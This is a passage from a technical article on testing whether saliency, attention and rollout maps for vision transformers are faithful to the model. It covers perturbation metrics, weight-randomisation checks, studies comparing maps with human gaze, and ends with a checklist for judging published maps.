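| Drop when replaced alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| Map with a mild mistake | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Map with a glaring mistake | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | −0.94 |

Deletion gives both maps the same score because they rank the patches in the same order. SaCo penalises the second map much more, since nearly all of its brightness is on the patch with no effect.

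SaCo doesn't measure whether a map's values are proportional to the effects. Any map with the right order scores 1, however steeply its values fall. Min-max scaling doesn't change F, because it shifts all the values by one constant and multiplies them by another. A sigmoid or a logarithm can change F if the map contains an ordering mistake, so a raw-score map and an attention map with the same mistake can get different scores.

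### Randomising the weights

Some maps look convincing because they follow edges and shapes in the picture, which are there whatever the model has learned. A weight-randomisation check exposes such maps by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones, redrawing the map, and comparing it with the original. If the two are alike, the map can't be showing what the model learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced checks of this kind and found that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels it was trained on.

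One test is to randomise a network's weights in stages, starting with the final classifier. Randomising the classifier turns the predictions into guesses but doesn't change last-layer attention or rollout, because neither is computed using the classifier. Neither map can therefore show how the classifier uses the class token. Gradient-based maps should change, because the gradient passes through the classifier first.

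Also randomising the transformer layers tests whether an attention map reflects training at all. It is best to compare the original values of the maps from the trained and randomised models, without min-max scaling. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still rank the patches badly.

Keeping the model and changing the image is just as useful. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM on the ResNet highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left for every wafer. This was hard to see when the heat map was laid over the picture, because the wafer's own pattern showed through. The average rank correlation between the map and the defective pixels was 0.04 for the ResNet and 0.02 for DenseNet, compared with 0.32 for rollout on the ViT. Both convolutional networks classified better than the ViT, so no one could have told from their predictions that their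 maps contained almost no information.

A map can also be stable without being faithful to the model, since a map that ignored the image would stay the same when the image changed. DenseNet's maps had an average similarity of 0.89 when the researchers slightly rotated or shifted the wafer or added noise, compared with 0.85 for the ViT's maps, yet DenseNet had the worst deletion area of the four models.

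### A metric that measured mostly noise

Nishankar and colleagues included two measures of faithfulness in their benchmark of 13 methods on eight models. One, faithfulness correlation, replaces several random sets of pixels, one set at a time, and records the change in the model's output for each. It then correlates these changes with the sums of the map's values over the same sets. A good map should give a clearly positive correlation.

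All the average correlations lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test over the eight models and the 11 methods that work on all of them found no consistent ranking (p = 0.57). The test excluded Rollout and AttnLRP because they ran only on ViT-B/16, where their correlations were also close to zero (−0.023 and −0.009).

The settings may explain much of this. Each set contained only 224 of 50,176 pixels, fewer than the 256 in a single 16×16 patch, and they were scattered over the image, so removing them can hardly change the output. The benchmark also used only 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, and the median standard deviation in the benchmark was 0.234. A single image's score therefore varied about as much as it would by chance.

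The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. A pixel that counts strongly against a class then looks like one that counts strongly for it, although removing one would raise the class score and removing the other would lower it. For methods with signed values, this could lower the correlation even if the original map were right.

The other measure removes pixels 448 at a time and correlates the change in output at each step with the map's values. It separated the methods somewhat better, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). On ViT-B/16, rollout scored lowest of the 13 methods (−0.120) and RISE scored highest (0.089). These correlations are so small that neither result is much help in judging an individual map.

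Nishankar and colleagues say their finding applies to the standard settings, not to every test of faithfulness. That seems right, since the breast MRI study could distinguish its methods from random order by removing whole patches in ranked order. A tie between methods is informative only if the test has been shown to detect differences.

Results for one model are also a poor guide to results for another. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the map's brightest point fell on the object, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was only 0.35. Results can also depend on the software. Two implementations of Grad-CAM on the same ViT differed by a factor of seven in how much their maps changed when the input was altered slightly.

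### Does attention explain the answer?

Researchers working on text models have debated since 2019 whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued that it does not. As *There is More to Attention* summarises their case, shuffling the attention weights often leaves the prediction unchanged, so the weights are not faithful to it. On the other side of the debate, the paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter for the point that plausibility matters too. It also cites Bibal and colleagues, who argue that attention can be *an* explanation of a model's behaviour even if it is not *the* explanation.

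Part of the dispute is therefore about what "explanation" means. Attention weights can be enough for a readable account of where a model gathered information, but they offer only a hypothesis about what would change its answer.

The shuffling argument is also limited because tokens can matter even when shuffling their attention weights leaves the output unchanged. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but identical value vectors v. The output is v however one shuffles the weights, but changing what all three tokens contain would change the output. Different weights can also lead to the same answer through different intermediate computations, in which case the original weights still describe the computation the model performed.

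This also applies to images, because patch tokens grow more alike with depth too. Shuffling the last layer's attention weights might therefore barely change the model's answer, even if the object was essential to it.

The evidence from text doesn't fully apply to vision transformers, because Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, which can also move information between words without attention. In a plain ViT, attention is the only operation that moves information between patches, so the attention in all the layers together must matter. A single heat map from the last layer may or may not capture the important part, depending on the model.

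Perturbation tests can measure a map's faithfulness. In the breast MRI study, removing patches in order of last-layer attention gave a deletion area of 0.407 (95 per cent interval 0.390 to 0.425), well below the interval for random order (0.479 to 0.546). The intervals for insertion overlapped. The attention weights therefore contained some information about what the prediction depended on, though less than the best map for a single class. Part of the lead over random order may have come from choosing the right slice, because the researchers multiplied each slice's attention map by the weight that a second transformer gave the slice.

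### A plausible map can be unfaithful

A faithful map can look wrong to people, so plausibility has to be measured separately from faithfulness. *There is More to Attention* reports both kinds of measurement for the same maps.

The study's method, the Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM), tries to remove noise from rollout. It multiplies the attention matrices through the layers separately for each head, instead of averaging the heads first. In each head's result Â_h it keeps only unusually large values, then adds the heads together:

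$$
A_{\text{RFEM}}=\sum_h \max(\hat A_h)\;\mathbf 1\Big\{\frac{\hat A_h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\ge K\Big\}
$$

μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of the values in Â_h, and K sets how far above the mean a value must be to meet the condition. The bold 1 equals 1 for entries that meet it and 0 for the others. A head that spreads its attention evenly has few values far above its mean, so it adds little to the map. RFEM-Class, the version for one class, multiplies the attention by its gradients before combining the layers.

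The threshold makes the map look cleaner by discarding differences between patches. Patches that pass it in the same heads get the same value, however much their original weights differed, and patches that fail it in every head get zero. Many patches therefore have tied values, and a perturbation test removes them in an arbitrary order.

The researchers compared the maps with human gaze on photographs of Mexican buildings (MexCulture) and with mouse-tracking data on everyday scenes (SALICON). The gaze columns give the linear correlation between the saliency map and the human attention map, and the deletion columns give the area under the deletion curve.

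| Method | Gaze, MexCulture | Deletion, MexCulture | Gaze, SALICON | Deletion, SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.550 | 0.324 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.323 | 0.603 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.676 | 0.321 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.312 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.414 | 0.630 | 0.324 |

On the buildings, RFEM-Class is best on both measures. On SALICON, filtering rollout raises the correlation with gaze by 0.053 but lowers the deletion area by only 0.001, so the maps became more plausible without becoming noticeably more faithful by the deletion test. AttnLRP has the best deletion score on SALICON, but it scores 0.494 on a measure of how well a map distinguishes viewed points from the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

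The difference between the two collections may come from the viewers' tasks. People viewing the buildings had to identify the architectural style, which was also the model's task, so they had reason to look at the same details.

As a baseline for photographs, the study includes a map with a single bright blob in the centre. On ImageNet, this map scored 1.26 in a test that compares removing the highest-ranked parts of an image with removing the lowest-ranked parts. A random map scored 0.02. RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69, so all three contain far more than a bias towards the centre.

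### When better agreement comes with worse predictions

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared maps from several kinds of network with eye-tracking data. None of the networks was trained on the gaze data. The researchers trained one version of the ViT in full and another with its pretrained backbone frozen, and made the ViT maps by relevance propagation.

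| Chest X-rays, test set | Fully trained ViT | Frozen ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 81.3 | 73.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity to gaze | 0.482 | 0.653 |
| Linear correlation with gaze | 0.162 | −0.043 |

Freezing the backbone raised the similarity score and lowered accuracy. Stefani and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and accuracy don't necessarily rise together. They also suggest that a frozen backbone could give more meaningful explanations in medical imaging, but this is harder to support because the correlation with gaze fell slightly below zero. On bird photographs and faces, freezing lowered the similarity score as well.

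The two measures can disagree because Jensen-Shannon similarity gives high scores to maps that are spread out like the gaze data. Suppose people's gaze divides over four patches as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A flat map, with 0.25 everywhere, has a similarity of 0.96 although it contains no information. A map with all its weight on the patch people viewed most scores only 0.60. When gaze is broad, smoothing a map can therefore easily raise its score, and this may have happened with the frozen model's maps.

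A map can also match marked defects well without being faithful to the model. On the MVTec photographs in the industrial audit, the ViT's rollout maps overlapped best with the defects, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the other models' Grad-CAM maps, so an inspector would probably trust them most. But they had the worst deletion area, at 0.770 compared with 0.413 to 0.671, which means that removing the areas they highlighted changed the prediction least.

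### Maps that limit what the classifier can see

One can build the model so that the map controls its input, instead of testing the map afterwards. A first stage processes the whole image and selects the relevant regions. A second stage makes the prediction from only the patches in those regions, with a binary mask blocking attention to all the others.

This guarantees that, with the mask held fixed, no change to a pixel outside it can alter the second stage's output. The mask has to apply from the input onwards, because if it acted only in the last layer, the visible tokens would already contain information from the hidden ones. It also has to be binary, since a patch with a small positive weight could still influence the result.

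The guarantee doesn't cover how the first stage selects the mask. That stage also processes the background, so changing the background can move the mask and change the prediction. If the stages are trained together, the first could even encode information about the background in the mask's shape, for example by selecting a wider region whenever the background contains water. One can check for this by changing the background once with the mask fixed and once with the mask recomputed. The prediction can change only in the second case, and the size of the change shows how much the background still influences it.

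The map also gives only an upper limit on which patches affect the classifier's output. Most of the patches inside the mask may have no effect, and a mask that includes the whole image would satisfy the guarantee without explaining anything. Ranking the patches inside the mask still requires a perturbation test.

### Judging a published map

- The caption should say which quantity the map shows, from which layers and heads, and how the authors scaled it.
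- A claim about the model's answer needs a perturbation test on that same model, with random order and, for photographs, a central blob as baselines.
- The result should hold for at least two ways of removing patches. For a ViT, one of them should be attention masking.
- The full curves are more informative than the area alone, especially over the first patches removed.
- The map should change when someone randomises the weights or swaps the image. A claim about one class also requires it to change with the class.
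- Maps that use the class score should not compete with attention or rollout without a note about the advantage this gives them.
- Overlap with objects and agreement with gaze support claims about objects and gaze. They are not evidence of faithfulness.
- The authors should have chosen the layer, threshold and other settings on different images from those in the test.
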